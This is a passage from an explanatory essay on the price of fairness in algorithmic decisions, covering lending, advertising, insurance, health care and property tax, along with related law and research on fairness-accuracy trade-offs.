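The frontier that Kozodoi and colleagues drew for each dataset gives a better estimate of the price. They pooled the results from all the methods, model types and training samples, then kept those that no other result beat on both profit and fairness. Compared with the most profitable model, bringing the gap below 0.2 lowered profit by at most €0.01 per euro lent, or 4.9% on average. Reducing the gap to zero lowered profit by more than 35%.

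The first figure is encouraging, but a gap of 0.2 is wide. It would let a lender approve 90% of older applicants who would repay and only 70% of younger ones, with the same 20-point gap among applicants who would default. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022), a later benchmark of 12 methods, counts a similar measure as fair only when it is below 0.1.

The measure can also be zero when error rates are unequal, because the two gaps can cancel out. Suppose recall is ten points lower for younger applicants than for older ones, and the false positive rate is ten points higher. The measure is then zero, even though the lender rejects a larger share of the young people who would repay and lends to a larger share of those who would default. The measure may have had a correlation of 0.95 with the gap in selection rates partly because that gap combines the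 same two gaps with different weights.

The researchers read the frontier off the test data, so some results may be on it by luck. It is still much more plausible than the average over methods. Narrowing a large gap costs a few per cent of profit, and closing it completely costs far more, as expected from the square law for small moves.

### A baseline that loses money

Later credit research has added few reliable estimates of lost profit. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes work on a large UK credit dataset in which machine learning models predicted more accurately without systematically worsening fairness. This result concerns accuracy and doesn't show what a fairness requirement would cost. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a model in which requiring equal outcomes can leave even the protected group worse off, because firms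 then have less reason to invest in accurate predictions.

Bansal (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, measured profit using simulated applicants. Each loan earned 10% interest, and each default lost 70% of the loan. The model without a fairness adjustment lost $180,000. Equalising approval rates for men and women raised the loss to $398,000, while equalising them by race raised it to $450,000. Removing gender and race from the model reduced the loss to $154,000 and narrowed the gender and racial gaps in approval rates.

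The ordinary model in the last result was far from the best available policy, because a lender that made no loans would have lost nothing. With those terms, a loan breaks even only if the applicant has an 87.5% chance of repaying, and the model was evidently approving many people below that level. When the baseline is this poor, almost any change can look like a gain or an enormous loss, so the result is weak evidence that fairness increases profit. For the same reason, it isn't useful to report the extra $218,000 lost by equalising approval rates for men and women as 121% of the baseline loss.

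Bansal's simulation only partly supports the idea that equal recall costs less than equal selection rates. Equal recall cost $85,000 less for race but $6,000 more for gender.

### Coupons in an online shop

Digitec Galaxus, the largest online retailer in Switzerland, supplied the data for a test of fairness in marketing. A model predicted which visitors would leave without buying, so that the shop could offer them a discount coupon. An unnecessary coupon wastes money, and failing to offer one can lose a sale. Researchers estimated both costs from typical profit margins in the industry.

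With no fairness requirement, 91.5% of men and 83.7% of women received a coupon. The researchers used reject option classification to bring the two rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other, which raised the average cost of mistakes from $0.508 to $0.551 per visit, or 8.5%. Equalising error rates instead of coupon rates raised the average cost by 9.1%.

The adjustment replaced cheap mistakes with expensive ones, so accuracy barely reflected the extra cost. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.3% for men and from 83.3% to 80.9% for women. Although the drop was smaller for men, they accounted for 77% of the extra cost, because they spent more and each lost sale to a man cost $4.24.

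The 8.5% is a rise in the cost of mistakes, and the percentage fall in total profit could be much smaller. The data covered only 400 visits, and each of the 30 random test samples contained 80, about 16 of them by women. The percentage is therefore a rough estimate for one shop.

### Advertisements and competing bids

Online advertising is more complicated because advertisers compete for the same people. Suppose a training college will pay the same amount to reach men and women, but cosmetics companies bid heavily for women. The college loses more auctions for women, so more men than women see its advertisement, though nobody intended this.

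Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulated a platform that decides whether to show each person a given advertisement or something else. If the advertiser pays α for a click, the person clicks with probability p, and the alternative is worth β, the platform gains the most by showing the advertisement whenever p is above β/α. Stronger competition to advertise to women raises β for them, so a woman must be more likely to click before the platform shows her the advertisement.

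In the simulation, the price of fairness depended heavily on why the groups differed. When men and women were equally likely to click and faced the same competition, fairness cost nothing. When only the competition differed, enforcing any of the fairness metrics cost the same. When women's average probability of clicking was 0.5% and men's was 4.8%, equalizing selection rates cost the platform 4% of its revenue, about 400 times as much as equalizing precision or recall.

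The 4% loss is a share of total revenue, which includes what the platform would have earned by showing something else in the same slots. In these settings, the opportunity advertisement adds only about 43% of that total, so the loss is roughly 9% of what the advertisement contributes.

Competition can also lead to levelling down. If competitors bid enough for women, the platform's most profitable way to equalise is to show the advertisement to fewer men without showing it to any more women. Baumann and colleagues prevented this by requiring the platform to keep the total number of showings constant, which put the cost on the platform instead of its users.

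Other work on auctions found smaller losses or even gains. In experiments, *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) found only a minor loss of platform revenue when an advertisement had to reach different groups equally. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, a theoretical paper by Di Yuan, Manmohan Aseri and colleagues, allows for advertisers changing their spending in response to the rules. It finds that making an advertiser bid equally for all groups can weaken competition and widen the gap in exposure, whereas the platform can strengthen competition and increase its revenue by topping up bids until exposure is equal. Revenue can rise because the original auction was not the most profitable one, given how advertisers react.

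### Meta's fairness system, tested with real advertisements

The best evidence on actual advertising costs comes from Meta. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, the company built a system that compares the people who see an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. If a group is underrepresented among the viewers, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids without access to individual users' race or gender.

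Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's fairness system by buying advertisements in pairs. Both advertisements in a pair had the same content and a one-day budget of $20, but the researchers labelled one as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on. They ran 36 pairs, covering hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance.

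The system reduced racial differences. Without it, the audience differed from the researchers' estimate of the eligible audience by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 tests for race. The system brought the difference below 10 points in every test, and below 5 points in 15 of them. Most gender differences were already small.

On average, advertisements under the system reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with a hair product advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it. The advertisers paid the extra cost, and the experiment didn't measure the effect on Meta's revenue.

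As with the credit benchmark, only part of this loss was necessary. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing the advertising budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to credit and employment advertisements, but it seems to have much less effect on them. The audience for the hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system. It was 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled the advertisement as housing, and 55–60% when they labelled it as credit or employment. A weaker adjustment may cost less simply because it changes the audience less.

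### Setting a limit on the loss

A business can also decide how much it is willing to lose and then look for the fairest policy within that limit. *Yielding Fairness* (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on insurance, credit and fraud data. In its set-up, a company decides which accounts to pass and which to block. Each account has an expected value, such as the return on a loan, and an expected loss, such as the cost of default. When the company blocks an account, it gives up the value and avoids the loss.

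The company wants to prevent as much loss as possible without blocking more than 10% of total value. The best rule ranks accounts by

expected value / expected loss

and blocks those with the lowest ratios. Suppose two customers each have an expected loss of €20, but one is worth €50 to the company and the other €10. Their ratios are 2.5 and 0.5, so the rule blocks the less valuable customer first, although both are equally risky. If one group tends to have smaller accounts, the rule may block more of its members for that reason alone.

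The paper counts a hypothetical customer complaint when the rule blocks an account that another reasonable rule would have passed with the same limit on blocked value. One alternative rule ranks accounts by expected loss, and the other ranks them by expected loss minus value. For each group, the main comparison measures the value of the accounts with complaints as a share of the group's total value. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' shares.

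To narrow the gap, the researchers added penalties for blocking accounts that would lead to complaints. They chose the policy with the smallest gap among those that prevented at least 95% as much loss as the original rule. If the original rule prevented €1 million of losses, the new policy could allow up to €50,000 more in losses. They chose it using separate validation data before measuring the results.

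Across seven data sources, penalties that differed by group closed an average of 22 percentage points more of the gap than penalties that were the same for everyone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). With three more sources, the advantage fell to 9 points (p = 0.60). Results for the group-specific penalties ranged from 54 points better in Australian motor insurance to 88 points worse in Norwegian motor insurance. In the German credit data, which Kozodoi and colleagues also used, the typical difference was zero.

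Results this varied could easily hide a real advantage, but they don't show that a company needs group-specific penalties. In the paper, going further and removing every complaint would have given up about 40% of the prevented losses in the Australian motor insurance data and 18% in similar Belgian data.

### Lending law and group membership

The law partly determines whether a lender may use group membership at all. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending on nine grounds, including race, religion, sex, marital status and age. A lender that set a lower cut-off for one race than another would normally be treating applicants differently on a prohibited ground.

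The rules on age are looser. Regulation B, which implements the act, lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. A US lender could therefore have more freedom to adjust decisions for the under-25s in Kozodoi and colleagues' benchmark than for racial groups, and its price of fairness could be lower.

The law on unequal outcomes has been less stable. US regulators long held that a neutral lending rule could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without sufficient business justification. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing this form of liability from Regulation B. It also proposed new limits on special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, which are among the few ways lenders can openly use group membership. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair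 Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted claims under that Act based on unequal outcomes.

Fairness research often refers to the four-fifths rule, under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines and isn't a general safe harbour for lenders. It can give very different results for gaps of similar size. At the Swiss retailer, women's coupon rate was 7.7 percentage points lower than men's but still more than 90% of it, so the retailer would have passed without any adjustment. In Bansal's simulation, the approval gap between men and women was 7.4 points, but the lower rate was only 27% of the higher one, which fails the rule.

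European Union law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by race or sex in services such as credit. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The law sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers further grounds, including age, but allows different credit conditions when objective criteria justify them. It also bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to assess creditworthiness. The EU's AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and lets developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only under strict conditions.

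These rules affect methods differently. Reweighing uses group membership only while the lender is building its model. Reject option classification and group-specific thresholds need it for every decision, so a ban on using it when making decisions would rule them out.

If group membership helps to predict profit, a ban on using it can lower the value of the baseline policy. A lender should then compare its fairness-adjusted policy with the most profitable policy it may legally use. Otherwise, it would count the cost of obeying the ban as part of the price of fairness. Obeying the ban can cost little. Removing gender from the coupon model left its predictions about as good as before and narrowed the gap in coupon rates from 7.7 to 3.1 percentage points.

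A ban can also make the remaining gap much more expensive to close. Suppose the employment agency knew only its applicants' scores and had to treat everyone with the same score alike, using lotteries where necessary. Equal selection rates require 40% of the places to go to group B, but group B makes up only 14% of people who score 0.8 and 31% of those who score 0.6, compared with 40% at 0.4 and 45% at 0.1. The agency's best option would be to give all 200 places to people who score 0.4 and none to those with higher scores. It would reach 80 people in need instead of 134, and the programme would lose its entire value of €54,000. With group-specific thresholds, equal selection rates cost €6,000.

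Real lenders know far more about applicants than a single score. Some of that information is correlated with group membership, so a lender can use it to narrow the gap without using membership directly. Meta's system similarly adjusts bids without access to anyone's race. The loss would then usually fall between the two extremes. But a lender that chose a variable because it stands in for race could still face a discrimination claim.

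## When fairness costs nothing, or only seems to cost something

Some studies report that a fairer policy was also worth more than the one it replaced. This negative price means that the baseline was not the best policy available. The baseline may have maximised the wrong objective or used less information than the fairer policy, or the organisation may not have searched hard enough for the best policy. A price of zero can occur even when the baseline is the best policy, either because it already meets the fairness requirement or because tied scores allow swaps at no loss.

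Suppose the employment agency has been using an old score that reaches only 120 people in need, so its programme is worth €40,000. It then switches to the score from the earlier examples and also equalises selection rates. The new policy reaches 128 people and is worth €48,000. Without the fairness requirement, the new score would have reached 134 people and been worth €54,000. The better score therefore added €14,000 and the requirement cost €6,000. Comparing only the old and new policies would make fairness look like an €8,000 gain.

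### Records that understate one group

An algorithm can only maximise accuracy on the data it has. If those data misrepresent one group, the policy that is most accurate on them may not be the best one in practice, and a fairness requirement can correct this. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that under certain conditions the requirement corrects it completely.

Suppose an employer learns whom to hire from past records of two groups. The best possible rule hires the same share of each group and makes the same proportion of mistakes, η, in both, so the groups have equal base rates. The records for group A are accurate. The records for group B omit some people who would have done the job well, or wrongly mark them as failures.

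In the invented numbers below, η is one third, and four out of five good workers in group B are missing.

| | Group A | Group B, in reality | Group B, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers the best rule hires | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Poor workers the best rule hires | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Good workers the best rule rejects | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Poor workers the best rule rejects | 200 | 100 | 100 |

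The records list 20 good workers and 50 poor ones among the people in group B whom the best rule would hire. An algorithm that minimises mistakes will therefore reject everyone in group B. Measured against the records, it makes 230 mistakes in total, while the best rule makes 260.

Now suppose the employer requires equal recall. The best rule meets this requirement even on the biased records, because it hires 200 of 300 good workers in group A and 20 of 30 in group B. The algorithm can no longer reject all of group B unless it also rejects all of group A, which would bring the total to 330 mistakes, so it chooses the best rule. On the records, the requirement seems to add 30 mistakes. It actually prevents 50, because the best rule makes 300 mistakes among the 900 people, while rejecting all of group B makes 350.

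When missing good workers are the only problem, equal recall recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population and β is the share of its good workers who remain in the records. The first term reflects the extra mistakes from rejecting the people in group A whom the best rule would hire. The second does the same for group B, as the records show it. In the example, the left side is about 0.16. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, equal recall works however severe the bias is, even when the records both omit and mislabel good workers, as long as some remain correctly recorded.

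Other fairness requirements do less well. Requiring equal selection rates fails in the example because the best rule hires half of the recorded people in group A but only 70 of the 180 in group B. Equalised odds works when good workers are missing from the records, but not when the records mark some of them as failures, because hiring those people then counts as a false positive.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that bias affects good workers in group B at random, whatever their other characteristics, and that the best rule already has equal recall. If the best rule doesn't have equal recall, the requirement moves the employer away from it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of bias and data, but still assumes that the most accurate classifier is fair. The employer can't tell from the biased records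 alone whether group B has fewer good workers or has only lost more of them from the files.

### Health costs in place of illness

An organisation can also have accurate records of the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It affected millions of people, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that tools of this type covered more than 200 million.

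At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness, and because Black patients had less access to care, they had lower costs than equally sick White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, so checking its accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Correcting the disparity is a gain if a hospital measures value by how ill its enrolled patients are. If the hospital measures value by their costs instead, it could conclude that the correction loses value, because some of the new patients would have lower bills.

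Here a fairness requirement is no substitute for a better outcome measure. In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' hospital example, which also used costs, requiring equal recall nearly halved the number of Black patients enrolled. The reported price of 11 high-cost patients is a poor measure of how much illness the programme would leave untreated. A hospital should first decide what it wants to predict, then find the best policy for that outcome, and then calculate the price of fairness.

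### Neighbourhood data and property tax

A policy can also fall short of the best policy because its model lacks information. American counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, so an error in the assessment causes an error in the tax bill. Most assessors have sparse data, which pulls their estimates towards the local average. Suppose two similar houses would sell for $100,000 and $300,000 because they are in different neighbourhoods. An assessor who ignores the neighbourhood might value both at $200,000. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's price but 0.67% of the more expensive one's.

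*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 to test whether more information would make property tax assessments both more accurate and fairer. It measured accuracy by the average percentage error, and fairness by how much more heavily the tax fell on cheaper homes.

One experiment compared models that used three characteristics of each property with models that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in all but one of these. The three-characteristic models may have been so crude that almost any change would have improved them.

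The researchers therefore also started from the counties' own assessments and added Census data on the surrounding few streets, such as education, income and unemployment, but not race. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and the extra data made no clear difference in the other 1,381. Both improved in 229 of those 238 counties (96%), and one improved at the expense of the other in nine. On average, assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

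Neither experiment imposed a fairness requirement, so neither measured the price of fairness. The results show that many counties could do better on both counts with data anyone can download.

Whether fairness conflicts with accuracy also depends on the fairness metric. If every assessment matched the sale price, the tax would be perfectly proportional, and so perfectly fair by that metric. But if the metric is equal selection rates, even perfect predictions fail it when two groups have different base rates, because they select a different share of each group.

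Even in property tax, greater accuracy can come with less fairness. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County, Illinois, appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals mostly correct assessments that are too high, so when owners of expensive homes file most of them, assessments can become more accurate overall while the tax becomes less fair.

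### An identity linking error to unfairness

For yes-or-no outcomes, better predictions leave less room for some kinds of unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that

score gaps + calibration gap = mean squared error × difference in group share

The two score gaps are the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the outcome and the same difference among people without it. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Each gap gets more weight when it involves more people and when both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The difference in group share is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without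 it. The identity holds when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole.

The agency's scores have a mean squared error of 0.152. Group A makes up 66.4% of the people in need and 57.4% of those not in need, a difference of 0.0905. The right side is therefore 0.152 × 0.0905 = 0.0138, which Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness budget. The left side splits this budget as follows.

| | Gap (A minus B) | Weight | Contribution |
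|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, people in need | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.0067 |
| Average score, people not in need | 0.040 | 0.174 | 0.0070 |
| Need among people with the same score | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.0138 |

If better data halved the mean squared error, the total would halve too. Adjusting the scores without improving them can only move unfairness from one row to another. Suppose the agency could make the average scores equal in the first two rows without changing the mean squared error. The last row would then have to hold the whole 0.0138. On a weighted average, people in group A would be at least 5.7 percentage points more likely to be in need than people in group B with the same score.

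In practice, fairness adjustments often make predictions worse, which increases total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin tried several fairness methods on the COMPAS data and found that methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total. Adding more information about defendants lowered both prediction error and total unfairness.

The identity is a limited guide to policy because gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a small total can hide large gaps. It also doesn't cover selection rates, and better predictions can increase the value lost by equalising them, as they did for the agency with 289 places. For outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as house prices, accuracy and the total are less closely linked, and a more accurate model can have a larger total. The property-tax results are therefore separate evidence, not an instance of this rule.

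### Many models with the same accuracy

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. If one wrongly rejects 15 women and 5 men and the other wrongly rejects 10 of each, they are equally accurate, but the second treats women better. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can almost always find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates if they look.

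Where US law allows discrimination claims based on unequal outcomes, a company that shows a business need for its policy may still lose if an alternative would meet the same need with less disparity. Black and colleagues would require companies to search for such alternatives before using a model, because companies have the data and already compare many models for accuracy. Developers could vary the inputs, the treatment of missing data and the training settings, then choose the model with the least disparity among those that perform about equally well.

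Saying that two policies perform "about equally well" can hide a real loss. With a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, the agency's policy with equal selection rates would count as just as good as its best policy, even though it loses €6,000.

The best-known real search ended in a disagreement of this kind. Upstart, an American company that assesses borrowers with machine learning, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, along with different training settings, and treated an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Several models with smaller disparities met that standard. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would unacceptably reduce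 accuracy and declined to adopt it. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether a model performed well enough.

### How far the search can go

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ask when a trade-off becomes unavoidable. They measure a policy's utility as recall minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ reflects how harmful false positives are. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a policy with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the current utility is no higher than

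1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome.

With perfect foresight and no limit on places, the agency would train all 289 people who need it, 32% of group A and 24.25% of group B, for a value of €173,400. The cheapest way to equalise the rates is to train 31 more people in group B who don't need it, at €400 each, which reduces the value to €161,000. The agency's actual policy is worth €54,000, so in principle a policy with equal selection rates could match it or do much better.

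But the agency can't find that policy from its scores, because it doesn't know who is in need. If its scores already use all the available information, then, apart from ties, no other policy it can find is as valuable as its best one. Laufer and colleagues make the same distinction. Their theorem refutes the claim that a company must accept a disparity for mathematical reasons alone, but it doesn't show that a usable alternative exists.

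They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A company with full information about its population can still get very close, so this difficulty is not a good reason to skip the search.

Overfitting is a more practical problem. Someone who has seen both the old and the new applicants can write a rule that selects exactly the good applicants in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless. A valid comparison therefore needs data that nobody used in searching for a rule.

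The paper tested a simple search on the Adult income data. The researchers trained thousands of similar models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They drew 100 at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and evaluated that model on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models considered.

| Model and search method | Change in selection-rate gap (points) | Change in utility |
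|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. Utility rose for the random forests and fell for logistic regression and the decision tree. The fall was significant for logistic regression, but the decision tree's could have been due to chance. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, no search made a significant difference.

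These gains are modest, and they look better than they should because the comparison is with an average model. A company would normally choose its most useful model, so the random forest results don't show that it could increase fairness without losing usefulness compared with the best of the 100. With resampled data, the random forest that looked least unequal was also the least unequal on new data only 37% of the time, so a company acting in good faith will sometimes reject a model that turns out to be fairer.

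### Testing whether both can improve

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether an algorithm can be made fairer and also more accurate for each group. The analyst splits the data at random, uses one part to find an alternative algorithm, and uses the other to check whether it improves on both counts. Repeating the split several times and taking the median p-value makes it harder for an analyst to manipulate the test by rerunning a single split until it gives the desired answer. The improvement is significant at the 5% level only if the median p-value is below 2.5%.

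The researchers applied the test to the health-cost algorithm, using records of 48,784 patients at a hospital that automatically enrolled the top 3% by risk score. They counted a policy as more accurate if the patients it enrolled had more chronic illnesses the following year, and as fairer if that number differed less between Black and White patients. Their alternative predicted illness directly.

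| Average across seven splits | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, Black patients enrolled | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Chronic illnesses, White patients enrolled | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 0.25 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get a place. The alternative enrolled sicker patients from both groups and nearly closed the gap, with a median p-value of 0.0001. The test supported the claim that the disparity could be reduced by up to 64% without losing accuracy, or accuracy increased by up to 9% without losing fairness.

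The result depends on measuring accuracy by illness. When Auerbach and colleagues measured it by health care costs instead, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that the hospital's algorithm could not be made both more accurate and fairer, though this doesn't prove the hypothesis true. The change shows how an organisation can defend a disparity as necessary by choosing a convenient objective.

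### The objection to the trade-off itself

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object to treating fairness and accuracy as rivals. Accuracy usually means agreement with recorded labels, and those labels can reflect past discrimination. American lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants for decades. A model trained on records that mark such applicants as likely defaulters will repeat the mistake and still score well on accuracy.

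They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness". Researchers could just as reasonably speak of the cost of accuracy, but they rarely do, so they end up having to justify fairness but not accuracy. They also don't accept that collecting more data about marginalised people is an obvious remedy.

The point about labels is right whenever the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as in the health-cost case. The point about language is also valid, since the agency can describe €480 as either the cost of closing one percentage point of the gap in selection rates or the gain from leaving it open.

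Neither point removes the trade-off. An organisation below the frontier can improve both fairness and accuracy, and many organisations are probably in that position. Once an organisation has corrected its outcome data, added the useful information and searched its models properly, any further gain in one reduces the other. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* acknowledges that its property tax results may not hold for assessors already close to the frontier.

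The law can keep an organisation in that position even with excellent data. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) consider a lender that must use a single model for everyone, even though applicants' characteristics predict default differently in two groups. A model that fits one group well may fit the other badly. With unlimited data, the lender would know exactly how accurate each possible model is for each group, but it would still have to decide which group should get the more accurate predictions.

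## Costs and gains that appear later

The employment agency's €6,000 price for equal selection rates covers a single intake, but training also changes people's later prospects. Suppose the 30 people in group B who gain places each bring the agency an extra €500 of benefit in later years, and the 30 people in group A who lose places would each have brought €300. The later gain is then €200 per swap, or €6,000 in total, which cancels the price. If the two figures were reversed, the price would double to €12,000.

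Decisions also determine what an organisation can learn. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If it underestimates how likely one group is to repay and rejects most applicants from that group, it collects few records that could correct the mistake.

### Delayed impact in lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how a bank's lending changes its applicants' credit scores. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default. For someone with probability ρ of repaying, the expected change is

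c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain after repayment and c₋, a negative number, is the change after default. People without a loan keep their scores. The delayed impact on a group is the average change across all its members.

The bank usually loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, so under the model's assumptions the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. A bank that only maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, but it turns away some people whom a loan would help.

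In an invented example, a bank earns €100 when a borrower repays and loses €400 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Repaying adds 75 points to the borrower's score and defaulting removes 150, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%. The disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance.

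| Share of group given loans | Bank's profit from the group | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | €1,000 | +10.5 |
| 40% | €0 | +12.0 |
| 44% | −€600 | +10.5 |
| 72% | −€4,800 | 0 |
| 100% | −€9,000 | −10.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the relationship between the first and last columns the outcome curve. Here, extra lending helps the group until 40% of its members have loans. Beyond 44%, the group does worse than under the most profitable policy, and beyond 72% its average score falls.

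How a requirement of equal selection rates affects the disadvantaged group depends partly on the size of the other group. Suppose 80% of the other group have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. If the groups are the same size, the bank's most profitable common rate is 40%, which is also the best rate for the disadvantaged group. If the other group is three times as large, the bank prefers to keep lending to 80% of it. The bank must then also lend to 80% of the disadvantaged group, and that group's average score falls by 3 points.

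Requiring equal recall can also make a bank lend too much to the disadvantaged group. If that group's recall was already higher, the requirement can make the bank lend less to the group than it would with no requirement. Liu and colleagues found settings where equal selection rates help the group and equal recall harms it, and settings where the reverse happens. Both requirements are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because the bank would otherwise lend the group too little.

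A more direct option is to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without losing more than a set amount of profit. In the example, a limit of €1,000 is enough to reach the best rate of 40%. If the groups are the same size, requiring equal selection rates leads to the same 40% rate and costs €4,000, because the bank also halves its lending to the other group. But the direct option works only if the bank can predict how loans will change people's scores.

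Experiments with real credit scores from 2003 matched the theory. But the experiments used assumed changes in those scores, so they don't show that loans affect people in this way.

### One round and many rounds

Jabbari and Wang use a similar model to study the lender's loss. Their fairness rule caps the difference between the groups' average scores after lending at α. Over one round, the price of this rule can approach 1, which means the lender loses almost all of its profit.

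Suppose the two groups start with almost equal average scores. Everyone in group A is certain to repay and would gain one point from a loan. In group B, a loan changes neither the bank's profit nor the borrower's score on average. Lending to everyone in group A would open a gap of about one point. If the rule caps the gap at α = 0.05, the bank can lend to only about 5% of group A and loses about 95% of its profit. The rule keeps the averages close by blocking loans that would help both the bank and the borrowers, while group B gains nothing.

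The price can also be high when the groups are nearly identical. If a loan would harm 99% of each group and the other 1% follow the same pattern, lending to that 1% of group A raises the group's average by only 0.01 points. The rule then costs the bank something only if α is below 0.01.

Jabbari and Wang propose an investment policy for lending over many rounds. The bank lends to people whose scores are expected to rise, even if it loses money on them at first. Once these borrowers reach the top score, the losses stop and the profits continue. For example, the bank might lose €20 on a borrower in each of the first ten rounds and earn €100 in every later round. Compared with earning €100 in every round, it would earn 12% less over 100 rounds and 1.2% less over 1,000.

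This calculation counts a euro in round 1,000 the same as a euro today. If the bank discounts each round by 5%, the shortfall is at least 48% however long it keeps lending.

The theorems also rely on strong assumptions. One version requires eligible borrowers to be almost certain to repay. Lending to borrowers with a 99% chance of repaying loses money on average only if one default costs the bank more than the profit from 99 repaid loans, so few real borrowers who meet this requirement would need the bank to invest in them. Another version assumes that a loan raises the expected score at every starting score, which rules out the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about.

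The proof that the gap narrows also leaves out differences between groups in the share of people who are eligible. Suppose 70% of group A and 50% of group B are eligible, and eligible people score 80 while everyone else scores 40. The group averages are 68 and 60. If all eligible people reach 100, the averages become 82 and 70, and the gap grows from 8 points to 12.

In the paper's long-run simulation, one million people went through 100 rounds of lending. Group A made up 70% of them. Its average score was 90 out of 100, and group B's was 70. The chance of repaying rose linearly with the score. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives: one maximised immediate profit, one limited the expected gap to 0.01, and one forced it to zero.

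The investment policy's success shows that maximising immediate profit was a poor baseline for a lender planning 100 rounds ahead. It doesn't show that a fairness requirement earns back what it costs the lender, because the policy has no such requirement.

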